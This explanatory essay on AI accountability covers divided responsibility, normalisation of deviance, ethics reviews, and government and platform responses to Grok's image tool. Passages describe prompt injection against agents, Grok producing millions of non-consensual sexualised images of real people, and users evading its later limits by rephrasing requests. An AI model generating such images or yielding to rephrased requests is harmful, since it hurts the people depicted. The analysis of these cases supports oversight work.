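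The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a small part. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 while writing about government officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*.

### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum held that people should answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and were at fault. She described four barriers that make this harder when computers are involved, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) re-examined them for machine learning. When many people contribute to a system, the problem of "many hands", it is hard to tell who caused the harm. Talk of "bugs" makes it hard to tell whether anyone was at fault, because people treat software errors as natural hazards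 that nobody can prevent. Blaming the computer draws attention away from the people who built and deployed it. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where companies own and profit from software but use their terms of service to deny responsibility for what it does.

One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer had reused software from an earlier model and left out some of that model's hardware safeguards. Neither decision looked especially dangerous by itself, but the old software had seemed reliable only because the hardware had kept its faults from hurting anyone.

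Machine learning involves even more people. One group chooses the data, another trains the model and a third monitors it in use, and all of them may rely on a model that a different company trained. Errors are also easier to excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. If it achieves that rate, they can call every missed cancer an expected error, even if a more careful team would have missed fewer.

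A system can be unreliable even when no single part is much to blame. Suppose an agent needs ten components from ten teams, and each component works 98% of the time. If they fail independently, the agent works only about 82% of the time. Every team can truthfully report that its component is reliable, and unless somebody is responsible for testing the whole agent, nobody has to explain why it fails about 18% of the time.

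### Engineers along the supply chain

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm. But wherever they worked in the supply chain, they nearly always thought that dealing with it was the job of someone outside their own team.

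A person who made general-purpose tools compared the work to making equipment for a pipe factory. Someone might use the pipe for gun barrels, but the toolmaker did not know how to stop that "because I didn't make the gun". This is "just a tool" reasoning applied one step further from the final use. An engineer who built translation demos on top of other people's software did not take full responsibility for that software, and thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality software to the defence industry worked close to the users, but program managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

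Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Programmers have good reason to work this way, since nobody can keep a whole operating system in mind. But the same habit can make not knowing who uses the software look like good engineering. Growth adds to the problem. One participant knew all his project's clients and was confident that none did harm, but expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000.

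The customer at the end of the chain may not know about the risks either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential, it may not realise it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when two suppliers' products interact. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

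Teams can also leave the problem to regulators. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*. A development lead in healthcare said that strict regulations made the team think about ethics even less, because the rules already covered it. That may be safe where the rules are good, but it means nobody looks for harms that the rules don't mention.

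Some engineers did act on what they saw. One woman watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the proposed system would record their breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. Another team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies the person. In both cases, someone had noticed a specific use that the team could make harder. The woman may have been the only person on her team to look closely at the videos, so nobody might have objected if the work had been divided slightly differently.

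Widder and Nafus suggest three ways forward. Companies could keep modular work but have each developer add known faults and limits to a document passed on with the model. They could strengthen the links between firms through contracts and through customers who ask suppliers hard questions. Or they could build systems for one particular use, together with the people affected. Their example of the last is a patient intake form that took 19 months of weekly meetings with community health workers. Few companies would accept that pace for an ordinary product. Better questions from customers seem the most practical starting point, because a supplier that wants the sale has a reason to answer. The interviews can't show whether any of the three would reduce harm.

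### How IBM developers ranked risks

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers for *The Perils of Agency*, the most detailed study of these decisions for AI agents. Each developer came from a different product team, and their agents did work such as customer support and computer maintenance.

Before the interview, each developer chose the three most worrying of eight principles, such as privacy or reliability, and rated how relevant various related risks were to their product. The researchers randomly picked five of the risks the developer had rated as relevant, and the developer ranked them by importance and explained the order. Finally, each developer took one risk they had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against each.

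Risks got attention mainly when they threatened the product's success. The table shows how many developers mentioned some of the main considerations, in the ranking task or elsewhere in the interview.

| Consideration | Effect on dealing with the risk | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | Encouraged it | 14 |
| Users' willingness to adopt the product | Encouraged it | 13 |
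| Severe failures in live use | Encouraged it | 12 |
| Regulation | Encouraged it | 11 |
| Engineering cost of safeguards | Discouraged it | 22 |
| Risk seen as another team's or outside one's role | Discouraged it | 15 |
| Loss of performance | Discouraged it | 12 |
| Time pressure | Discouraged it | 9 |

Commercial motives often protect people too. One developer gave priority to leaks of personal data because clients always worried about them, and another, whose product answered questions about credit cards, said mistakes were intolerable because they could cost users heavily. This protection is weaker when the people at risk aren't customers. An agent that harasses a stranger may work well for the person who bought it, so a team that judges risks by how they affect the product's success has little reason to look for that harm. Lee and colleagues found that developers paid less attention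 to wider effects such as job losses.

The 15 developers who saw risks as someone else's responsibility had some practical reasons. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security weakness, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that owned the tool, so the agent's developers had to work around it. Another developer promised to make an agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, but said that anything beyond that was the organisation's responsibility and that regulation was "not really my concern". A specialist can't be an expert in everything, so this is reasonable if somebody else really has the job. But nine developers said agents were too new for their organisation to have established guidance, expertise or clear responsibilities.

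Safeguards also have drawbacks. Restricting an agent's tools makes it safer but less useful, and extra checks cost money and slow it down. Seventeen developers worried that safeguards were inconsistent, often because they relied on another AI model. One said such a check introduced "another point of failure".

These counts show how many people raised a subject in conversation. The 24 who didn't mention regulation as a motive may still care about it. All 35 worked at one company, and the researchers chose people who had already dealt with risks in agents, so they were probably more aware of those risks than most developers. Even in a random sample, nine out of 35 would be compatible with anything from about 14% to 42% of developers, so the differences between 12, 11 and 9 mean little. The finding that developers judged risks by product success is more convincing, because it came up when they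 explained real choices.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Divided responsibility helps explain why nobody looks for a risk, but people also come to accept risks they have found and discussed. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept a known departure from its standards because nothing has gone wrong yet.

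Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They investigated, decided that the ring had plenty of safety margin and that a second ring would hold if it failed, and cleared the shuttle to fly again. It came back safely, and some erosion then seemed normal. When engineers found more damage after later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none.

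Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed safety rules, although many people assumed they had knowingly broken them to keep to their schedule. Exceptions were approved in formal reviews before each flight, and some engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had supported earlier shuttle launches. On her account, an organisation can't prevent such accidents just by removing people who ignore procedures.

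On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. They suspected that cold stiffened the boosters' O-rings, but their data looked weak, and NASA's managers challenged them. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice. In 2025, OpenAI similarly overruled testers who thought that an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, because its test results were good.

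The engineers had stronger evidence than they realised. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also examined the undamaged flights. It found that the rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights.

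### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the employee had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

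The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions each time it changed the classification. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but held off braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. It was also designed not to brake hard if that could only soften a crash, so it relied on the operator to intervene.

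Uber had already given up several other protections, each for an understandable reason. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the collision, the braking prevented it in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber also put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. A new tablet made the recording simpler, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

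If, for example, two people each miss a hazard one time in three, and their lapses are independent, both will miss it one time in nine. The real benefit of a second person might be smaller, because two people can distract each other, or larger, because few employees would watch television on the job with a colleague beside them.

Vaughan's term fits only part of this. Uber openly changed its rule on the number of operators, so having one person in the car no longer broke it. The term better fits Uber's checks on its operators. Uber banned phones and filmed every operator, but supervisors seldom watched the videos unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Finding that many through such infrequent checks should have suggested that there were many more violations.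 The operator in the crash had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance reward, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos.

The crash also shows the problem of many hands. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was clearly at fault, but Uber could have foreseen that some operators would stop paying attention to a car that usually drove itself.

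When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and had installed a system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Once Uber had a strong enough reason to solve the technical problem that had justified switching the braking off, it did so in less than nine months.

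### Why a clean record reassures too much

A string of successes is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it feels. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as an upper bound on *p* with 95% confidence. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%. At 100,000 runs a day, that would be about 300 failures a day.

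The true rate might be far lower, but the 1,000 runs aren't enough to show that. A developer would need 300,000 clean runs to be equally confident that failures will average no more than one a day. A company that moves from a small test to a large launch therefore relies most on its clean record when it has the least evidence.

Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, so the upper bound on the risk was about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The safe flights could not settle the dispute, because even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of completing all 24 safely. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

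By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop in Tempe about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would still be more than five per million miles, nearly 500 times the rate on American roads. The cars had also covered some of that distance with two people on board, so it was even weaker evidence of how safe they were with only one.

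The formula assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, which is often untrue of AI agents. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to these agents in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies increasingly let unreliable models take important actions, and relax or skip human checks because "it worked last time" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He is especially worried about prompt injection, the attack through hidden instructions that also threatens OpenClaw's users. A thousand safe runs may only mean that nobody has attacked yet. Once someone finds an attack that works, they can repeat it, and the failure rate may rise suddenly.

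A careful person can easily get used to approving whatever an agent proposes. At a failure rate of 0.3%, someone who reviews 20 actions a day would see a bad one only about every 17 days. After two weeks without one, reading each proposal starts to seem like a waste of time. One IBM developer gave a lower priority to function-calling errors, in which an agent uses a tool wrongly, partly because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore". That may have been a fair summary of recent tests, but no test could show that the agents had stopped hallucinating altogether.

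Rehberger argues from experience in his essay and doesn't measure how many organisations have relaxed their checks or how much harm followed. Willison points out that there had been no headline-grabbing cases of prompt injection causing real economic harm, and wonders whether anyone will care until there are. Their absence could mean that the danger is smaller than security researchers think, or that attackers had not yet found enough agents worth attacking. Developers can learn more by attacking their own agents than by waiting for such a case.

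### Which exceptions are tolerable

Every organisation has to accept some departures from its standards. Engineers write rules before they know everything, so some turn out to be too strict, and experience is a legitimate reason to relax them. All large programs have known bugs, and a company that fixed every one before release would never release anything. Vaughan studied a disaster, so we can't use her account to estimate how often such exceptions lead to one.

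Still, some exceptions are much safer than others. In the NTSB's view, the danger of removing one protection depends on which others remain and what they can do. Switching off Volvo's braking would have mattered less if Uber's own software had braked, or if a second person had been watching the road. The remaining protections also must not all fail for the same reason. NASA relied on a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold stiffened both rings. A developer who uses one AI model to check another should likewise ask whether the same misleading text could cause errors in both.

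How much freedom an agent should have also depends on how bad a mistake could be and whether anyone could reverse it. One IBM developer designed an agent so that "whatever the agent does can be undone". A team can reasonably give that agent more freedom than an agent that emails strangers.

Teams should decide in advance what result would end an exception. The same developer set a minimum success rate of 80% for the agent, believing that below this the agent was actively harming the system. The right figure depends on the task, and 80% would be far too low for handling medicines. But a fixed limit stops people from comparing each result only with the last one, as NASA's engineers did when they came to accept more and more erosion. Somebody also has to collect the evidence. Uber already had the videos that could have revealed its operators' phone use, and watching a random sample every week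 would have taken little effort.

NASA documented its decisions about the O-rings thoroughly and still lost Challenger, so writing an exception down isn't enough. The people who approve an exception need the power to refuse it, and they should have to approve it again whenever the system or its surroundings change. The UK AI Security Institute had sensible reasons for giving earlier, weaker models internet access during tests. If that permission had had an expiry date, somebody would have had to reconsider it before the institute tested Mythos 5.

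## Whether ethics codes, impact statements and reviews change decisions

Professional societies, conferences and universities have tried to make developers think about harm before it happens by publishing codes of ethics, asking researchers to write about the possible effects of their work, and appointing panels to review it. These measures cost less than lawsuits and can reach a project while it is still easy to change. But it is much easier to count the people who read a code or fill in a form than to find out whether any of them built something different as a result.

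The best test would assign developers to an intervention at random and then check what they built. No published study seems to have done both. Randomised experiments have measured what people say they would do, or how they see their workplace. Studies of research papers have recorded what people did, but without a comparison group. Surveys that ask researchers how a review affected them are even weaker evidence.

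### Randomised experiments

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's effect on the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company based its culture on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company based its culture on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

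The code made no detectable difference to how students or professionals answered any vignette. One vignette offered a choice between taking work home on a personal hard drive and staying late at the office. Whether or not they had seen the code, 84% of the professionals chose to stay late.

This experiment measured stated intentions, and with about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only shifts of roughly 27 percentage points or more on an evenly divided question. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the result mainly suggests that the code adds little to a general reminder. A code might still help in ways that a questionnaire can't test, for example by giving an employee grounds to refuse a manager's request. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, but others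 found no effect.

A more hopeful follow-up result from the same experiment suggests that remembering a past scandal may affect decisions. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software cut their pollution only when it detected an official test, and in response to one vignette, participants said whether they would write similar software. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned the scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students had agreed. If remembering the scandal made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two groups of students would appear by chance only about 1.3% of the time (p = .013). Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and the counts imply that 42 of them had agreed to write the software.

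McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might learn more from notorious cases than from a code. That is plausible, but this result only weakly supports it. The researchers could only group the students afterwards, by what they happened to mention, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Those students also knew how the story had ended, which wouldn't help them with a dilemma that has no famous precedent. The finding comes from one vignette, after 22 comparisons had found no effect from the code. Even if nothing in the experiment had any effect, 23 independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong about a quarter of the time.

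Discussion among colleagues has had better results than a code, though on a different measure. In *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues (2020) studied 184 members of 34 science and engineering laboratories. Laboratories in the treatment group spent two sessions, two and a half hours in total, discussing authorship and data management in one of their own projects. Four and a half months later, their members were more likely than those in the control group to report that discussion in the laboratory had changed their views on ethics. They also described these discussions as more respectful and were more likely to know of an authorship policy, but they were no more likely to report a data management policy.

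These were members' own perceptions, and only about 7% of laboratories enrolled and finished the study. The sessions were also about who gets credit and how to store data, so they are only indirect evidence of whether discussion would stop a team from releasing something dangerous.

Perceptions can improve while written plans stay the same. Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026), in *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, held similar discussions about data management in 19 laboratories at the University of Illinois, this time without random assignment. Survey answers improved about as much as before. They also asked for each laboratory's written data plan before and after the discussion. Of the 12 laboratories that supplied both, nine had changed nothing and two had made only minor changes. Some members said that daily habits had improved without anyone rewriting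 the plan, so an unchanged plan doesn't prove that the discussion had no effect.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the good and bad effects their work might have on society. The organisers promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement. The requirement changed what people wrote. Hardly any of the older papers that Birhane and colleagues examined had discussed harm, while *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) found that 90% of the 1,898 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020 made some attempt at a statement.

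Most statements were brief, with an average length of 169 words. Authors used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones, though counting words is a crude measure. The longest statement had 4,337 words and accompanied OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on ethical questions such as misuse. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias in 24% and privacy in 19%. Some authors mentioned no negative effects, and others described the benefits at length before adding a sentence about misuse.

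*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted papers. Most of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and more than 75% believed it had played no part in the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to reflect. The survey was open to anyone online, so it can't show how common these views were. It also relied on self-reports, and neither it nor the two studies of the statements measured whether anybody changed a project.

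In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed potential negative effects. The discussion itself was optional. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that only 32.9% of that year's papers discussed effects on society (*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*). The drop from 90% suggests that most authors had written about the subject only because they had to.

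Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the 2021 discussions, chosen at random. In 26, the authors proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five they had carried one out. Many left reducing harms to whoever applied the research or to future researchers, much as engineers in the AI supply chain left it to other teams. Some of the papers were theoretical and may have had no harm to reduce, but the number of authors who acted is still much less encouraging than the number who discussed the problem.

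NeurIPS also gave its ethics reviewers more power in 2021 by allowing papers to be rejected on ethical grounds alone. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. Two-thirds recommended adding material to the paper, and only 6% recommended removing anything. Whenever authors replied to suggestions, they were willing to adopt at least some of them.

### What authors did after an ethics flag

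The main machine learning conferences now use some mix of ethics statements, checklists and flags that let ordinary reviewers mark a paper as ethically worrying. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. ICLR also publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can follow what authors do next.

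Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, provide the best evidence of actual behaviour. They identified 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and found later public versions of 446. They compared each reviewer's concern with the matching parts of the old and new versions.

| What changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
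| Nothing visible that related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or the terms of release | 14 |
| Mainly methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 |

In 83% of the papers, the authors did not change the research itself. In the other 76, they made changes such as adding safety tests, removing identifying information or restricting access to data.

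An unchanged paper doesn't always mean the review failed. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and some authors were already taking suitable precautions. The study would also miss projects abandoned because of a flag. Nishi and colleagues found no later version of about 1,400 papers, and if authors had dropped 6% of those because of the flag, they would outnumber the 76 that visibly changed. But the study had no comparison group of similar unflagged papers, so some of the 76 may have changed for reasons unrelated to the reviewers.

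The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Of the three authors who agreed to interviews, one called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research, and another described it as "really about an editorial process".

An author who disagrees with an ethics flag can sensibly wait for new reviewers. If each of four new reviewers has a 20% chance of raising the same concern, there is a 41% chance that none will. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer could then judge whether the concern still applies, without having to accept the earlier verdict.

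### Stanford's condition on grant money

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place before research begins. Ordinary human-subjects boards don't consider how other people might later use the results, so in 2020 a group at Stanford arranged for an AI grant programme to withhold funding until applicants had completed this separate review.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes an ethics review of funding proposals. Applicants write a page or more about how their project could harm society and how they will design it to prevent that harm. The organisers added the design requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. At least two faculty members from different fields read each proposal that the funding programme wants to support. They either pass it with comments or ask the applicants to respond, sometimes more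 than once.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year and asked for a response on 16, including all six of the largest. It eventually supported every proposal. Some of the commitments it obtained were modest. One team planned a sensor to detect stress at work and had named oppressive employers as a danger. After talking to the panel, the team promised to explain in every paper why its privacy protections mattered, but an employer who copied the sensor could leave those protections out.

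Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their design. Among those the panel had asked to respond, the figure was 67%. The published version by Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), *Ethics and Society Review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%, which is wide because the sample was small. If the review had influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't answer, the share for all 35 would be about 38%.

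These changes are self-reported, and the study had no control group and no measure of what applicants thought beforehand. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Applicants also had reason to be polite about a process their colleagues ran, although outsiders conducted the interviews. When interviewers asked for details, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made. One engineer's team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to point to a change but expected the review to shape their work. Another couldn't act on the panel's advice about data collection because the data had already been collected.

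The review has continued to grow. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and that deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of the institute's projects. In one case, researchers planned a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the application form helped them see that someone could use it to design poisons, and the panel pressed them for stronger safeguards. They consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for more help. This account comes from the people who run the review and doesn't establish what the team finally built. But the researchers considered the risk of misuse before they began the work, whereas Fabio Urbina's drug-discovery company did so only years later.

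Review by a faculty panel takes a lot of expert time. David Magnus, one of the founders, told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000.

### Tools that prompt developers to imagine misuse

Software could give similar prompts to far more people. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that suggests possible harms while people are designing an AI application. In a trial, participants who saw its suggestions for a program that detects toxic comments began to think of remedies without being asked, such as letting people appeal when the program removed their posts. One participant said they would rethink whether the feature was worth developing. These reactions show only what participants intended during the study session, and a developer with a deadline may soon forget such intentions.

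The tool also displayed reports of past AI incidents, which participants rated lower than its other features. Some found the incidents irrelevant to their own project, and some didn't want to spend time reading outside articles. This makes it harder to rely on famous scandals to teach developers caution. The Volkswagen vignette closely resembled the real scandal, but most developers won't find a past incident that closely resembles their own project.

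A badly designed prompt may do harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that an exercise meant to discourage such practices did not work as intended. In an exploratory analysis, people who had done the exercise found the practices more defensible and were more willing to use them than people who had not. The exercise may have encouraged participants to rationalise. When asked only for risks, Stanford's early applicants similarly explained why each one was unlikely. A prompt is probably safer if developers must also say what they will do differently.

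### Timing and consequences

Reviews seem most likely to change a project when they come before the main decisions and when the researcher must give a proper answer to get something important, such as funding. By the time a conference sees a paper, the authors have usually collected their data and finished most of their experiments. Changing the project may then mean repeating months of work, while adding a paragraph about limitations takes an afternoon. A grant applicant can still choose different data or decide not to build a risky feature.

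The evidence that early review changes more research than late review is weaker than the headline figures suggest. At Stanford, 58% of respondents reported an influence on their design, while only 17% of the flagged ICLR papers showed a change in the research. But the Stanford figure is self-reported, whereas Nishi and colleagues checked the papers. A fairer comparison uses the four of 16 Stanford interviewees (25%) who could name a concrete change. With so few people, that isn't clearly different from 17%. No study seems to have compared early and late review directly.

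There is somewhat better evidence that people respond to consequences. Once discussion of effects on society became optional at NeurIPS, two-thirds of papers left it out. At Stanford, among survey respondents whom the panel had not asked for a further response, 37% said they would go through the review again only if they had to. The ICLR histories are stronger evidence, because the same authors made promises while a reviewer could affect their score and dropped them afterwards. This fits the IBM interviews, in which some developers cited regulation as a reason to address a risk.

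But consequences only encourage authors to do what reviewers check. If ethics reviewers mostly ask for more discussion, as they did at NeurIPS in 2021, that is mostly what authors will supply. A reviewer who wants a safer release has to ask for a particular change, such as restricted access to a model, and somebody has to check later whether it was made. Stanford's plan to examine commitments each year, when researchers report on their grants, is a sensible way to follow up.

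These reviews also miss many of the people who build hazardous systems. More than a third of the NeurIPS papers in 2020 had an author from industry, so conferences have some influence over company researchers. But a company can release a product without publishing a paper, and the operator of MJ Rathbun needed neither a grant nor a conference. Companies could require similar reviews before giving their own teams computing time or new staff. Bernstein and colleagues suggest using hiring in this way.

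A conference could test at little cost whether following up on ethics flags leads authors to change their papers. It could ask all authors to disclose earlier ethics flags, then have an independent reviewer follow up a random half of the flagged papers. Researchers who didn't know which papers had been followed up could later check what the authors had changed. If follow-up raised the share of papers with real changes from 17% to 30%, a trial with about 330 papers would have a good chance of detecting the difference. ICLR reviewers flagged more than three times that many papers in 2026.

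## What laws, lawsuits and platform rules have changed

A developer can ignore most ethics reviewers with few consequences, but governments can fine a company or block its product, and a web host or payment company can put a site out of business within days. The best evidence of what such pressure achieves comes from action against tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Many governments and companies took such action in 2025 and 2026, and researchers could count much of the material these tools produced because it was public.

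### Grok's image tool

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. Anyone on X could tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask for changes, and Grok would post the result publicly. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that a "Spicy Mode" let people make explicit images with prompts as simple as "remove her clothes". They didn't need to find a specialised site to do this.

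These requests grew in late December 2025 and rose sharply on the 31st, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, estimated the share at 65%, using a broader definition that also covered men and children.

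The often-repeated figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from the same group, which found 101 in a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted swimwear as revealing clothing, so not every image would meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

Another count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, is reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). Over 24 hours, Grok's account produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, while five leading deepfake sites averaged 79. Users of those sites may make many more pictures that they never post.

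### Two restrictions in a week

On 8 January, eight days after Musk's picture, X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. But TechSpot reports that the limit applied only to requests in public replies. Free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by long-pressing an image in its app, and nothing changed in Grok's separate app.

In theory, X could identify paying users who broke the law. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune that people could easily give false details, and that limiting access to paying users did not change which images the model would generate. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the limit turned making unlawful images into "a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos people had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her already had paid verification.

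By then the European Commission had ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and regulators in India, Malaysia and France were investigating. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a formal investigation on the 12th, and California's attorney general announced one on the 14th.

Later on the 14th, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked Grok on X from generating pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis in places where such images are illegal.

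So many governments acted within a week that it's hard to tell which had the most effect. The best clue is X's country-by-country block, which X said it applied in the UK to comply with a law against creating non-consensual deepfakes. That is fairly direct evidence that a law changed a developer's product. It also means that X could have applied the block everywhere but chose not to.

The new limits were easy to get around. Grok ignored most requests to put women in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Verge found that people in the UK could still undress women in photos by rephrasing the request.

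### What the fall on X proves

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. The Paris nonprofit sampled about 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, and around half showed people, mostly women, in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a drop that large.

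The dates make the cause less certain. X announced its block on bikini edits on 14 January, so much or all of the later sample predates the announcement. X may have started blocking such edits before announcing it. The restriction to paying users may have driven away the people who made most of these requests, or a two-week-old craze may have been fading anyway. AI Forensics had no comparison group of users who kept the old version of Grok. Its first sample ended the day after Musk's bikini picture, so it missed nearly all of the surge.

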